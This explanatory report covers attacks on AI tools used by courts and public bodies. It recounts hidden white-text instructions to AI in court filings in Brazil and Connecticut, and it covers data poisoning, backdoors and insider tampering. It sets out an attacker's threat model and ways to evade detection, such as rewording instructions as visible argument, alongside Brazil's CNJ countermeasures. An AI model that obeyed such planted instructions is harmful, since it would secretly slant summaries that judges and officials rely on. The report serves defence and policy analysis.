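# Attacks on AI systems used by courts, governments, election offices and campaigns, and how to detect or limit them

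## Where public institutions use AI, and what an attacker would want to know

Courts, government agencies, election offices and political campaigns now use artificial intelligence (AI) tools for some of their reading and writing. Most of these tools are built on large language models, which learn from very large collections of text and can answer questions, summarise documents and write drafts. An attack on such a tool is a deliberate and usually hidden attempt to change its output, so that a judge, an official or a voter relies on a result the attacker chose. The harm an attacker can do depends heavily on what the tool does. Some tools summarise material for a person who then decides, some recommend a decision, and a smaller number carry out a series of steps with little supervision.

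### What the tools do

English town planning has good examples of AI used for summarising and recommending. A council consulting on its local plan can receive thousands of comments, which planning officers spend weeks reading and sorting. Greater Cambridge Shared Planning, which serves two councils, worked with the University of Liverpool on PlanAI, a tool for this job. It summarised three consultations in 16 minutes, compared with 18.5 hours by hand, according to MHCLG Digital's *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026), a post from the housing ministry, which funded the pilot. Greater Cambridge Shared Planning's *Development of AI for Public Engagement and Consultations* reports no significant difference in quality between the tool's summaries and the officers' own. Both accounts come from bodies with a stake in the tool, but the time saving would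 still be large even if they had overstated it considerably.

A second planning tool goes as far as making a recommendation on householder applications, such as those for extensions and loft conversions. The UK government's June 2026 announcement, *AI tool to slash planning decision times*, describes a prototype that sorts applications, summarises them and gives the planning officer an initial assessment. An officer reviews and approves every assessment before the council decides. Three councils tried it first. By the end of October the tool was called PlanAssist, and *Speeding up planning decisions with AI* (Larter and Thacker, 2026), written for its co-developer Google DeepMind, reported that it cut assessment times by up to 58 percent. Twelve more councils are to get it, according to GadgetBond's *UK rolls out Google DeepMind's PlanAssist AI for housing decisions* (2026). Some of the time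 saved presumably comes from officers reading less of each file themselves, which would make them less likely to notice a bad assessment.

Many American federal judges use AI, but mostly occasionally. Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) describes a December 2025 survey of a random sample of 502 judges, of whom 112 replied. More than 60 percent of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, and 22.4 percent did so weekly or daily, mainly for legal research and document review. These percentages are rough because more than three-quarters of the sample did not reply. Some early adopters also use AI to summarise lengthy filings, according to a National Center for State Courts report covered in Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*. That use deserves particular attention because the parties to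 a case write the filings and so control what the AI reads.

Election offices have moved more slowly. Of 834 local officials who answered the Brennan Center's *Survey Finds Election Officials Remain Concerned About Safety, Lack of Government Support* (2026), 16 percent used AI at work, twice the share of the year before. They mostly used it to draft social media posts and press releases or make graphics. Campaign professionals use AI much more. AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026), a March survey of 213 members of the American Association of Political Consultants, found that 57 percent used AI daily, up from 34 percent in 2025. It also found that 38 percent had used agents, which are tools that browse the web, manage files or complete a workflow with minimal human direction, but only 13 percent used them actively. Agents increase the risk from an attack because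 they may send an email before anyone can check it, whereas a person who receives a doctored summary still has a chance to catch it.

### The case for using them

In *Rewiring Democracy*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2025) make a broader case for AI in public institutions than the usual one, that it speeds up decisions. They describe democracy as "an information system that translates individual preferences into group policy decisions", which benefits from better information processing. They credit AI with advantages over people in speed, scale, scope and sophistication. They acknowledge that automation can do harm, citing examples such as Robodebt, the Australian scheme that sent mistaken repayment notices to hundreds of thousands of people. But they argue that an AI tool should be compared with the bureaucracy a country actually has, which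 is often opaque, biased or error-prone itself. They add that a court using AI should disclose the AI's role, make its criteria transparent, get the parties' consent and have a human available to review the outcome.

Robert Diab, reviewing *Rewiring Democracy*, doubts that those conditions are enough. Diab argues that people accept a verdict partly because human beings reached it by weighing the whole case with moral and social understanding. They may not accept a verdict as readily from a probabilistic system whose workings nobody can follow, even if they can appeal. This objection is strongest where AI comes close to judging, and weaker where PlanAI groups comments about traffic, because an officer and then elected councillors still weigh those comments.

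Neither side's argument in that exchange depends on anyone tampering with the tool, but tampering weakens the safeguards of disclosure and appeal. These protect a person who has some reason to think the result is wrong. They do much less when someone has secretly altered the result and it still reads well.

### Integrity, and what counts as an attack

Security specialists divide what they protect into confidentiality, availability and integrity. Confidentiality means keeping information from people who have no right to it, availability means keeping a system running, and integrity means that nobody has secretly or improperly altered the system, its data or its outputs. In *The Age of Integrity* (Schneier on Security, 2025), Schneier's examples of integrity attacks include deleting entries from criminal records and murdering a patient by removing an allergy note from their file. He argues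 that most attacks on AI systems are attacks on integrity. At a conference in March 2026, he said the security profession had neglected integrity for far too long (SC Media, *RSAC 2026*, 2026).

An outage is disruptive but obvious. If PlanAI had failed during the Cambridge trial, the officers would have known at once, and the failure would have taken up about 18.5 hours of their time. If the tool had instead run normally but played down one group of objections, nobody would have gone back to the originals, because nothing would have looked wrong. The distorted version would have passed into later documents and perhaps into the decision. Summaries are especially vulnerable to this because they leave things out by design, so an omission looks normal. Some outages do lasting damage, though, such as a voter information line failing on election day.

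Schneier's broad sense of integrity also covers honest mistakes. A narrower sense is more useful for thinking about attackers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards institute's catalogue of attacks on AI, leaves out flaws such as inaccuracy that arise without an adversary. The test is whether someone deliberately caused the result. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *AI in Action* (2026) describes an error in which a meeting transcript contained inappropriate words no one had spoken. PYMNTS mentions faults in court orders that the staff of two US judges drafted with AI, and as far as anyone has shown, those were errors too. Built-in bias also counts as an error rather than an attack. For example, a tool trained mostly on material from homeowners might handle tenants' letters badly without anyone intending it.

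If an employee of the vendor had chosen that material to weaken the tenants' case, the same output would have resulted from an attack. The output alone therefore cannot show whether there was an attack. Investigators also need to know who wrote the material the tool read, and who changed the tool and when.

### One stream of text

The most common way to attack these tools exploits how a language model processes text. The operator, meaning the company or agency that runs the tool, writes standing instructions called the system prompt, such as "summarise each comment neutrally in under a hundred words". The software joins those instructions to the user's request and the document, then breaks the combined text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From all of these tokens, those in the instructions and those in the document alike, the model calculates a likely next token, adds it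 to the end, and repeats the step until the answer is complete.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares this with an older weakness in databases, where attackers typed commands into boxes meant for data. Programmers largely fixed that by having the database handle commands and data separately, so that nothing a visitor typed could run as a command. A language model has no such separation. Developers can make an attack harder by marking which part of the input is the document, or by training the model to give priority to the operator's instructions. But David C thinks it very possible that no one will ever fully fix this weakness in language models, and advises designers to limit what the system can do once someone has misled it. For instance, a tool that processes emails from strangers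 should have no more power than a stranger would.

### Four kinds of access

The most useful way to distinguish the main attacks is by the access they require. Prompt injection requires the least. The attacker places text in material an AI reads so that the AI treats it as an instruction, and anyone who can send an institution a document can attempt it. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in their CV instructing the recruiter's tool to approve it for interview. Hidden instructions have also appeared in court filings in Brazil and Connecticut.

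Anyone who publishes on the web can try data poisoning, which means planting material in the data a model learns from or retrieves, in order to change its answers. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) stresses that this may require no break-in, since it can be enough to leave the material where future systems are likely to collect it. The people affected may see only an answer that draws on the planted page. When a tool searches the web and pastes what it finds into its prompt, data poisoning closely resembles prompt injection, in which the planted page contains commands to the model instead of false statements.

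Insiders and vendors don't need a trick like this, because whoever operates the system can rewrite the system prompt, switch to another version of the model or remove documents from the collection it searches. Operators routinely make such changes for good reasons, so a change is an attack only when someone makes it secretly or improperly to steer results. Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether that has happened.

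A model's developer has the deepest access because it controls the training. Someone there could install a backdoor, which is behaviour that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears, such as a name or a date. They could also install a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to advance one party's interests across many situations, which needs no trigger. Every institution that uses the model would inherit either one. The ranking by access is only approximate here, because an attacker who doesn't work for the developer can also create a backdoor by poisoning training data.

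### Six questions, and an invented city

A threat model is a statement of who might attack a system, what access they have, what they want and what would stop them. Six questions, put from the attacker's side, produce most of one:

1. What does the tool read, and can I write there?
2. Who can change it?
3. What decision depends on it?
4. How many outputs must I alter?
5. Who would notice?
6. Can the result be undone?

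A hypothetical city has received 1,200 comments on a plan to build flats on a former bus depot. Nine hundred are objections, and 500 of those mention flooding. The city's AI tool writes a short summary of each comment and one report that draws out the themes and separates support from objections. PlanAI does the same, according to the Local Government Association's *Greater Cambridge Shared Planning*. Eleven councillors will vote on the plan, and an investor in the scheme wants flooding to look like a minor concern.

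This person can submit text that the tool will read, because the city accepts comments and attachments from anyone. Only two city employees, the vendor's engineers and the company that trained the model can change the tool itself. The vote depends on the tool to the extent that councillors read only the report, which is likely with 1,200 comments.

The attacker needs to alter only one output, the report. A single sentence saying that some residents brought up drainage would be enough, whereas changing all 500 summaries that mention flooding would be laborious and risky.

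Whether anyone notices depends on what the city checks. Greater Cambridge lets people amend the summary of their own comment before they submit it, which MHCLG Digital presents as a way to build trust. In the invented city, that step would protect the individual summaries but not the report. Spot checks of the summaries wouldn't cover the report either, and they can miss altered summaries. If someone had altered 30 of the 1,200 summaries, an officer who checked 20 at random would have about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one (1 − (1,170/1,200)²⁰ ≈ 0.40). Searching the original comments for the word "flood" would take less work and would immediately show that the report was wrong.

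Before the vote, the city can undo everything by going back to the originals, if it kept them. After the vote, the developer has permission and may have signed contracts. An objector would probably have to go to court with proof of what the tool had read and produced at the time.

The answers would be different for an engineer at the vendor, who would not need to submit a comment. One line added to the system prompt could make the tool play down flooding in every report it writes, for this city and any other customer on the same settings. The word search would still expose the result, but officers who then searched the 1,200 comments for a hidden instruction would find nothing. Any surviving evidence would be in the vendor's own record of changes.

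## Hidden instructions in court filings in Brazil and Connecticut

An attacker can use a court filing much as the investor in the invented city used public comments. Someone with a stake in the result writes the filing, and an AI tool may read it before a judge or an opposing lawyer does. In 2026, courts in Brazil and the United States caught several people who had hidden instructions to AI in their filings. The two cases with the fullest public record are a labour claim in the northern Brazilian state of Pará and a privacy and discrimination suit in Connecticut. No one has shown that the hidden text changed the ruling in either case.

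### The Parauapebas petition

In the Brazilian case, a worker said he had been employed for three years without being registered, and he sought overtime, severance and other payments totalling R$842,500.87. His employer never filed a response or appeared at the hearing, according to Lerer's essay on the ruling, *When Text Became a Weapon*. On 12 May 2026 the 3rd Labour Court of Parauapebas upheld part of the claim. In the same judgment, it punished the worker's two lawyers for a sentence they had typed in white letters on a white background in their opening petition.

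*Quando a petição vira armadilha* reproduces the sentence from the judgment. It was in capitals, with the Portuguese word for "attention" misspelt, and was addressed to "artificial intelligence". It was an instruction to contest the petition superficially and leave the documents unchallenged, regardless of any other command. Daniel Sagin, who chairs the AI committee of the bar association in the state of Mato Grosso, wrote the article to warn other lawyers against the practice.

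The judge, Luiz Carlos de Araujo Santos Junior, fined the two lawyers jointly 10 percent of the value of the claim, about R$84,250, payable to the federal government. He also reported them to the Pará bar and to the office that oversees conduct in the regional labour court. The Code of Civil Procedure would have allowed a fine of 20 percent. By Sagin's account, the judge weighed the seriousness of the conduct and the need to deter others against the lack of actual harm, since the absent employer had produced no defence that the hidden text could weaken.

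The code normally leaves the punishment of lawyers to the bar, to protect their independence. The judge held that a lawyer loses this protection by acting as an "agent of sabotage" against the judicial system. He blamed the lawyers and spared the client because only a lawyer may draft such a petition. He also held that the offence was complete once the text was in a filed document, whether or not any AI had followed it. That makes the rule much easier to enforce, because it would be very hard to prove that one sentence had influenced a draft. Fining the lawyers directly is probably the part of the ruling most open to challenge, but none of the published accounts, including those American lawyers wrote in August and September, mentions an appeal.

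### Who found the text, and whom it was for

Galileu is a generative AI tool that helps Brazilian labour judges and their staff draft rulings. The regional labour court in Rio Grande do Sul developed it, and the Superior Council of Labour Justice then made it a national tool. According to the developer court's own statement, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Report 7314* (2026), Galileu detected the hidden passage while processing the petition, showed the user a prominent alert and excluded the passage from further processing. The judge then examined the text himself before deciding what to do about it.

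Sagin writes that people at the court noticed formal anomalies in the document and changed the font colour to reveal the sentence. Based on the public documentation of Brazilian court systems, he also doubts that they generally filter out hidden text. In Lerer's account, Galileu processed the petition and a court clerk changed the font colour.

Most likely, the software raised an alert and a person then changed the colour to see what was there. The judgment mentions Galileu, as Sagin acknowledges. Marques, in *Prompt injection*, also credits Galileu, as does Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*, but press reports like these may follow the developer's statement, and the developer has an interest in protecting its tool's reputation. Whether software or a person noticed the text first matters to other courts because they could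 run a software check on every petition but can't count on an observant clerk.

It is also unclear whose AI the lawyers had in mind. In Brazilian procedure the defendant, not the judge, contests a petition, and the defendant would normally challenge the claimant's documents. Read literally, the instruction therefore suits a tool used by the employer's lawyer, who might have asked it to draft a defence and received a weak one. Sagin allows for the defendant, his lawyer or the court as the target, while Lerer takes it to be the court's system. The wording doesn't exclude the court. The lawyers misspelled their first word and may have been just as careless in choosing the verb, and a judge's drafting tool that obeyed might have raised fewer doubts about the worker's evidence. But the employer's AI fits the wording better, and if that was the target, the attack failed because the employer never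 answered the claim.

Galileu's alert would not have helped that victim, because it went to the court, and a defence lawyer who uploaded the same petition to a commercial chatbot would not have seen it. Bush and Gray (2026) warn lawyers about this risk in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*. They advise lawyers to compare the visible page with the text that software extracts from it before giving an incoming document to an AI tool.

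### How white text reaches a model

A PDF file stores characters along with directions for drawing them, such as their position, size and colour, so white letters on a white page look like blank space. Most AI tools, as Sagin explains, use software that extracts the stored characters without their colour instead of processing the drawn page. The model then receives the white sentence as ordinary text in the middle of the petition. Anyone can check a document by selecting everything on the page, copying it and pasting it into a plain text editor, where any hidden words become visible.

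Some software instead uses optical character recognition (OCR), which converts a picture of the page into text. OCR can detect tiny or faint letters, but letters in exactly the colour of the page don't appear in the picture, so Sagin is right that OCR alone would miss them. Bush and Gray's claim that OCR also detects white or tiny text is therefore only partly correct. Sagin adds that modern tools rarely use OCR alone when the file already contains stored text.

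About a year before the Connecticut case, Scott Schlegel, a judge in Louisiana, worried that invisible instructions could bias the summary of a brief or influence a system that sorts cases, letting one party guide the court's tool without the judge seeing it. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) quotes his warning. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre described the same weakness in language models generally.

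A model that receives a hidden instruction may still ignore it. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* describes a test in which reporters uploaded the Connecticut motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision. ChatGPT ruled against the motion and, when asked whether the filing contained a prompt injection, replied that it had "noticed and ignored it". This is mildly encouraging, but the article describes no comparison with a copy without the hidden text, and the motion may have been weak enough to fail anyway. A chatbot's account of its own reasoning is also poor evidence of what influenced it. ChatGPT seems to have mentioned the hidden text only when asked, which is more worrying for a court. Techdirt describes informal tests by lawyers in which some models pointed out hidden text and others did not.

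### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group

Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, sued the New York Bariatric Group in October 2025, alleging privacy violations, discrimination and other wrongs. He wanted the court to declare the company in default, which can let a plaintiff win without a trial when a defendant fails to respond properly. The clerk refused. On 24 July 2026 Elliott filed a "Final and Conclusive Motion for Default" containing white three-point text under the heading and again at the end. The text was an instruction for any AI model reviewing the document to agree with it and work towards reversing the clerk's refusal.

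A person found the hidden instructions, without a software alert. According to Bush and Gray, Judge Walter Spader noticed unusual white space while reviewing the docket on paper, but 404 Media attributes the discovery to someone working for the court. White text still takes up space, and two of Elliott's filings had gaps that his others lacked.

On 31 July the court gave notice of a hearing and warned the parties about concealing text. Elliott hid more text on 3 and 4 August, according to QLS Proctor's *Self-rep sanctioned for hiding AI prompts in pleadings* (2026). It included a misspelt greeting saying he hoped the court couldn't see him, and a link to a video. None of it was an instruction to an AI, and at the hearing he called it a joke. Spader found it "stunning" that he had carried on after receiving notice.

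*Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes Spader's statement that the hidden instruction had no impact on a ruling because the court did not use AI to read filings. In preparing the sanctions decision, however, Spader used Google's Gemini to translate the Parauapebas judgment and the AI features of Westlaw, a legal research service, to check his authorities. He wrote that the reasoning and the decision remained his own. The Parauapebas judgment quotes the Brazilian lawyers' command word for word, so Gemini processed it unless Spader left that passage out. Nothing suggests that the command had any effect. Still, a court that does not use AI to read filings may give it other outside documents, such as exhibits in a foreign language.

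Connecticut had adopted rules on AI only in June. *In the age of AI, litigators must read between the lines* (Ward, 2026) explains that the rules require people who file documents to verify any citations and evidence that AI produced, and that the drafters had not thought of someone planting instructions for another person's AI. Spader instead relied on older principles, the certification of good faith that every filer makes and the court's inherent authority over its own proceedings. He compared the hidden text to an ex parte communication, a message to the judge that the other side cannot see or answer. The law firm Alston & Bird considers this comparison the crux of the decision. It is a strong basis for a sanction because it covers any concealed message, whatever software the court uses.

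Spader penalized Elliott by barring him from filing electronically, so Elliott must now take his documents to the clerk's office on paper. Spader imposed no fine, let the lawsuit continue and allowed Elliott to prepare his filings with AI. He called the order "the narrowest measure that reliably addresses the conduct".

Elliott objected, in comments to 404 Media, that light-grey text could survive in a paper filing that court staff later scan. This is possible, because OCR can sometimes pick up faint print. But white text disappears when printed on white paper, and grey text that a scanner can read is usually visible to a careful reader too. A larger limitation is that the order binds only Elliott, so everyone else can still file electronically.

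### The claim to be testing the court

Elliott said in his defence that he had been "auditing" the court's AI as a dutiful citizen. Some of his motions had come back with only the word "DENIED", and he said he wanted to find out whether anyone was reviewing them. In an email to 404 Media, he argued that the instruction would either go undiscovered, if the court had no AI reviewing filings, or confirm that an AI had processed the document.

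He was wrong about both. No AI was reviewing filings, and a person discovered the text. The instruction was also a poor test of whether an AI was reviewing filings, because it asked for agreement. If Elliott had won his motion, he could not have told whether an AI had obeyed him or a judge had found him persuasive. An honest test would have asked for a harmless, recognisable sign instead of the ruling the tester wanted. On Spader's reasoning, even that would have been improper if Elliott had hidden it. Spader pointed out that Elliott could have raised the court's possible use of AI openly in his filing.

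The worry behind the defence is more reasonable than the method, because a litigant who receives a one-word denial cannot know whether a person considered the argument. A Brazilian lawyer who admitted hiding text in a Supreme Court filing said he was similarly distressed that the lower courts had not examined his client's point. Courts could reduce this suspicion somewhat by disclosing where they use AI, as Schneier and Sanders recommend, or by adding a sentence of reasons to a denial. These measures would not stop someone who simply wanted to win, but either would make it much harder to believe that hidden text was meant as an audit.

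### From Paraíba to Brazil's Supreme Court

Sagin notes that the state court of Rondônia had published a technical note on hidden commands before the Parauapebas case. CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), a similar note for judges in the state of Minas Gerais, warned of a new and sophisticated kind of procedural fraud. In June a judge in Sousa, in the state of Paraíba, fined a lawyer a total of R$32,800 for hidden commands in a petition, according to PB Agora's *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos* (2026).

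The first case to reach Brazil's Supreme Court came from Minas Gerais, where a public servant had lost her post at the state prosecutors' office in a dispute over racial quotas. The court's technology department alerted Justice Cristiano Zanin's office to hidden text in one of her lawyer's filings. *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado* (Macia, 2026) describes two identical passages that ran to more than 400 words, argued for the appeal and suggested the outcome. The lawyer admitted hiding the text, called it an "improper measure" and said his client knew nothing about it. When online voting opened on 25 September, Zanin and Justice Alexandre de Moraes voted to fine him two minimum wages, or R$3,242. Zanin also referred the matter to the bar and to federal prosecutors. He said he did not use AI to analyse cases.

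This text differed from the one in Parauapebas because much of it was legal argument, and most of it would have seemed ordinary in black type. If it had worked, it would presumably have done so by giving a model a favourable account to copy into its summary. A filter for commands addressed to an AI might miss such a passage, but comparing the visible page with the extracted text would reveal it.

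On 30 September, Moraes fined a different lawyer R$5,000. This lawyer was defending a man accused over the 8 January 2023 attacks, when a crowd invaded the buildings of Brazil's presidency, Congress and Supreme Court. According to *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema* (Pontes, 2026), the hidden line was an instruction to deny all of GPT's commands. The court's technical staff classified it as a possible attempt to bypass security mechanisms or override the official system's instructions.

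It is hard to see how that line would have helped the client. A tool that followed it might not have processed the petition at all. That would make this closer to an attack on availability than on integrity, and easier to notice. The lawyer denied inserting the line and said he had received the finished document from another lawyer and only filed it. Moraes referred him to the bar and told federal prosecutors to consider whether he had committed a crime.

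### How many attempts, and how many work

No Brazilian or American authority appears to have published a count of attempts. The National Council of Justice, which oversees Brazil's courts, welcomed a proposal to shift the debate on prompt injection from isolated episodes to managing a continuing risk (CNJ, 2026). Its technical note suggests that officials expect the problem to last. The council has also issued recommendations on safeguards.

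Brazil has much of the data needed for a count. The council's national repository, Codex, held about 144 million cases and 3.6 billion documents in 2023, all converted to plain text. Sagin argues that any later audit of this collection would easily find hidden commands. An audit probably would find a line in capitals addressed to artificial intelligence, but the 400 words of argument from Minas Gerais would be much harder to spot, because conversion to plain text removes the one feature that marked them as hidden. Auditors would have to check the original files.

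Even a complete count of the caught attempts would not give a success rate, because a hidden instruction that worked unnoticed would leave a normal-looking summary and ruling in the court's records. The people who get caught may also be clumsier than those who don't.

The known cases are weak evidence of how a court's AI tool responds to hidden instructions. By its developer's account, Galileu set the passage aside before processing the petition. Spader's court had no AI reading filings, and Zanin says he does not use AI for his analysis. None of these cases involved an unprotected court tool processing a hidden instruction, so the failures don't show that the method doesn't work. There is also no evidence that it has corrupted rulings on any scale.

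### Whether sanctions deter

Litigants need to alter only the AI's account of their own case, and they can do it without tampering with the tool itself. But they are unusually exposed as attackers, because they put their names on the filing, the court keeps it, and the other side receives a copy. The result may also be reversible. Sagin notes that proof of serious manipulation could allow a party in Brazil to argue that the ruling was void. Punishment should therefore deter litigants better than it deters someone who posts a web page anonymously.

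How well a fine deters hidden text depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a lawyer receives 30 percent of whatever the client wins, and hidden text raises the chance of winning the whole claim by five percentage points. The hidden text is then worth 1.5 percent of the claim to the lawyer (0.30 × 0.05). A fine of 10 percent of the claim outweighs that gain once the chance of detection exceeds 15 percent (0.015 ÷ 0.10). These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the example shows why even a large fine does little if courts rarely check for hidden text.

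The Supreme Court's fines of a few thousand reais would hardly matter in a valuable case. Referral to the bar is probably a more serious threat to lawyers because it puts their careers at risk. Self-represented litigants don't face that risk, and Elliott kept hiding text after a judge warned him, although by then he was hiding jokes. Techdirt thought he got off fairly lightly.

The dates of the Brazilian rulings after May are a poor guide to whether the Parauapebas fine deterred other lawyers, because some of those caught later may have filed their documents before they could have heard of it. In the Parauapebas case, at least four months passed between the petition and the judgment, since the case number shows that the claim dates from 2025.

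Punishing whoever signed a document risks punishing someone who did not know about the hidden text. The lawyer in Moraes's case says this happened to him. Sagin mentions that some firms keep notes to staff in white type in their templates, and these can end up in a filed PDF by accident. Bush and Gray add that OCR and accessibility features can leave legitimate hidden text in a file, so a flag should prompt a person to look and should not count as proof. In Parauapebas, the content ruled out an innocent explanation, because no ordinary template would contain an order to an AI to go easy on the petition. Still, holding signatories responsible gives lawyers a strong reason to check a colleague's document before filing it, and Sagin says the copy-and-paste test takes five seconds.

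## Brazil's safeguards for court AI, and what European law requires

On 9 June 2026, within a month of the Parauapebas judgment, Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ) unanimously approved a technical note on protecting court AI from hidden commands and similar attacks (*Nota Técnica N. 2635739*, 2026). By then the Superior Court of Justice had also found prompt injections in petitions in its own cases, according to the note.

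The council advises courts to treat everything in a case file as untrusted data, including attachments, metadata and text that OCR software reads from scans. It places the main defence at the stage where software extracts a document's text, before the model receives it.

### One petition, from file to summary

Suppose a worker's lawyer files a 40-page petition for unpaid overtime. Page 12 contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI to describe the overtime as undisputed.

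Ordinary extraction software would pass that sentence to the model without its colour. In the council's design, the software also keeps the text's source document and page, letter size, colour, contrast with the background, position, layer, opacity and rotation, and whether anything covers it. The white sentence therefore comes with evidence that a reader could not have seen it.

The council sets no threshold for how faint text can be, so a court has to choose its own. One possible measure is the contrast ratio that web designers use to check legibility, (L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05), where L₁ is the brightness of the lighter colour and L₂ that of the darker, each between 0 and 1. The ratio ranges from 1 for white on white to 21 for black on white. Flagging text with a ratio below 1.5 would catch the white sentence and very pale grey text, but also some watermarks and faded stamps.

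Scanned petitions are harder to check. A searchable scan is usually a picture of the page plus an invisible layer of text, so a simple rule against hidden text would flag every word. The court would do better to run its own OCR on the picture, compare the result with the stored layer, and look more closely at words that appear only in the layer.

The software next puts the text a reader would ordinarily see into a "canonical" text, which the model uses as its main source. It stores white or tiny letters, hidden layers, comments, unusual metadata and text outside the visible page separately as suspicious content. The council would prefer that a different system from the one that writes the summary do this sorting. This is a sound choice, because a program that only measures the colour of a sentence can't be misled by what the sentence says.

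The council also advises that the system preserve the suspicious text, since it may be evidence of misconduct. The system should log the technical reason for setting the text aside and let a person review it. The court should then certify the discovery in the case record, including the type of concealment, the system's response and the model version. In Parauapebas, Galileu's alert went only to the court. A certificate in the record would also have informed the employer's lawyer, though perhaps too late if the lawyer had already given the petition to another AI tool. The council leaves any punishment to the judge.

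The model then receives the canonical text, marked as external material. It has to answer in a fixed format, which the council calls a response contract. For a summary, the fields might be the main facts, claims, legal grounds, relevant documents, disputed points and any uncertainties, preferably with a page reference for each. A tool that classifies cases should give its suggested class, its confidence, the evidence it used and the alternatives. These fields limit what the model can write, and a reader can check each entry against the page it cites.

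A filter outside the model checks each answer for material such as passwords, sealed information and passages from the system prompt before anyone sees it. It can also search for phrases such as "julgo procedente" ("I uphold the claim"), to stop a summarising tool from producing something that looks like a ruling. That check will raise false alarms, because an accurate summary of an appeal may quote the ruling under appeal. Alerting a member of staff would therefore usually work better than blocking the answer automatically, and the council allows either.

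### Why a slanted summary can pass the filter

Output filters work much better against leaks than against manipulation. A filter can search for a password or a passage from the system prompt because programmers can define that text in advance, but a summary that favours one party may contain no forbidden words. The council acknowledges that such a summary can look impartial even though a hidden instruction has shaped it, and concludes that output filtering is necessary but not sufficient.

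Page references narrow this gap. If the summary contains a fact that the petition does not support, a clerk who checks the reference will find the error. The references help less with omissions, because if the petition makes six claims and the summary lists five, all five references can be correct. The council includes omissions among the anomalies that reviewers should look for, but reviewers need some way to find them. A list of the pages that the summary never cites would help and would be easy to produce.

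The last safeguard is human review, which the council warns may become a formality, particularly in courts with heavy caseloads, unless the reviewer has logs, sources, marked suspicious passages and a description of how the system should behave. A clerk who receives only a summary may not notice that it has been manipulated, because it may still read well. Rodrigo Badaró, the council member who presented the proposal, argued in the CNJ's decision that it is not enough to say that the judge still decides. AI tools also affect how courts sort and prioritise cases and what information a judge sees first.

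Good logs also help investigators find out whether an instruction worked. The council wants courts to keep the source document, the versions of the model and system prompt, the settings, the input and output, and the name of the user. With those, a court could rerun the petition with and without the suspicious passage and compare the answers. It would need several runs of each, since a model can give different answers to identical input. If a court rents its model, the company may have withdrawn the version the court needs, so the contract should cover access to old versions.

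### The same sentence in black type

Suppose the lawyer instead types the sentence on page 12 in ordinary black letters and words it as advocacy, arguing that any fair summary should treat the overtime as undisputed. The sentence passes every visibility check, so the software includes it in the canonical text and logs nothing suspicious. Marking the petition as outside material may make the model less likely to follow the sentence, but doesn't guarantee that it won't. The output filter would not flag "undisputed", because it is a normal word in a legal summary.

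The fixed format still gives some protection. If the summary lists the overtime as undisputed and cites page 12, a clerk who turns to page 12 will find only the claimant's lawyer saying so. A stricter format would help more, because whether a point is in dispute depends on what the other side has argued. The tool could leave that field blank until it has processed the defence.

Forcing the sentence into the open also lets the employer's lawyer see and answer it, which removes the unfairness that Judge Spader compared to a private message to the court. But court staff may still not read it, because courts use summarising tools partly so that staff can read less. Even in black text, the sentence would be easy to miss in an appendix of several hundred pages.

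A court could hardly ban such sentences, because a petition is meant to persuade and no clear line separates a forceful argument from an instruction. Software that judges the meaning of a passage might catch the most blatant examples, and the council lists semantic detection among its advanced measures. However, the audit tests it lists mostly cover hidden text, misleading scans, active links and poisoned document collections, and none covers visible instructions. Auditors could add such a test under the council's general call for varied scenarios, and they should, because visible instructions are the obvious next step for a lawyer who knows that the court checks for white text.

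### Whether anyone can eliminate prompt injection

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection, and in December 2025 described a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority for them. If an organisation cannot tolerate the risk that remains after precautions, a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

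The note from the Brazilian council (CNJ), published six months later, is consistent with this. It describes the risk as inherent in models that process material from users or third parties, and proposes measures to mitigate it. Neither body expects a product to solve the problem, and David C advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

Filters that look for known phrases are especially weak because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction. More sophisticated detectors also tend to be much weaker than they appear when the attacker knows about them and adapts. A detector that catches every example in a fixed test set may therefore do poorly against someone who keeps trying. The council similarly warns that very short tests in audits can create a false sense of security.

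A lawyer who tests an attack on the court's own system has to sign and file each attempt, so the court has a chance to notice the early failures. David C recommends logging because attackers usually have to refine their methods. But if the court relies on a widely available commercial model, the lawyer can test the attack privately on the same model and file only the version that works.

David C's preferred remedy, limiting what a system can do once someone has misled it, is also less useful to a court than to the owner of an AI agent. A summarising tool that cannot send an email or move money can still mislead a judge. Courts would benefit more from limiting how far anyone relies on a summary without opening the file.

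### What Brazilian courts have to do

The technical note is a set of recommendations. The CNJ sent it to courts for their information and, in the words of its covering message, for "eventuais providências" (any measures they see fit to take). Binding rules on the subject may follow.

Courts' existing duties come from an earlier measure, CNJ's *Resolução Nº 615* (2025), which the council adopted in March 2025. Courts must register their AI tools in Sinapses, a national platform for storing, testing and auditing AI models. They must register low-risk tools before putting them into use and high-risk tools before development begins. Court case systems that use AI must also display the models and versions they run. This gives outsiders at least some information about who has changed a tool and when.

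The resolution also requires AI suppliers to keep court data confidential and show that their security meets current standards, and a court may demand an outside audit. The technical note would add contract terms to counter manipulation, such as safe extraction from PDFs, separation of hidden text, logs, and a link between each answer and its source. The council recommends including these terms in new contracts and adjusting existing ones gradually, to avoid interrupting essential services.

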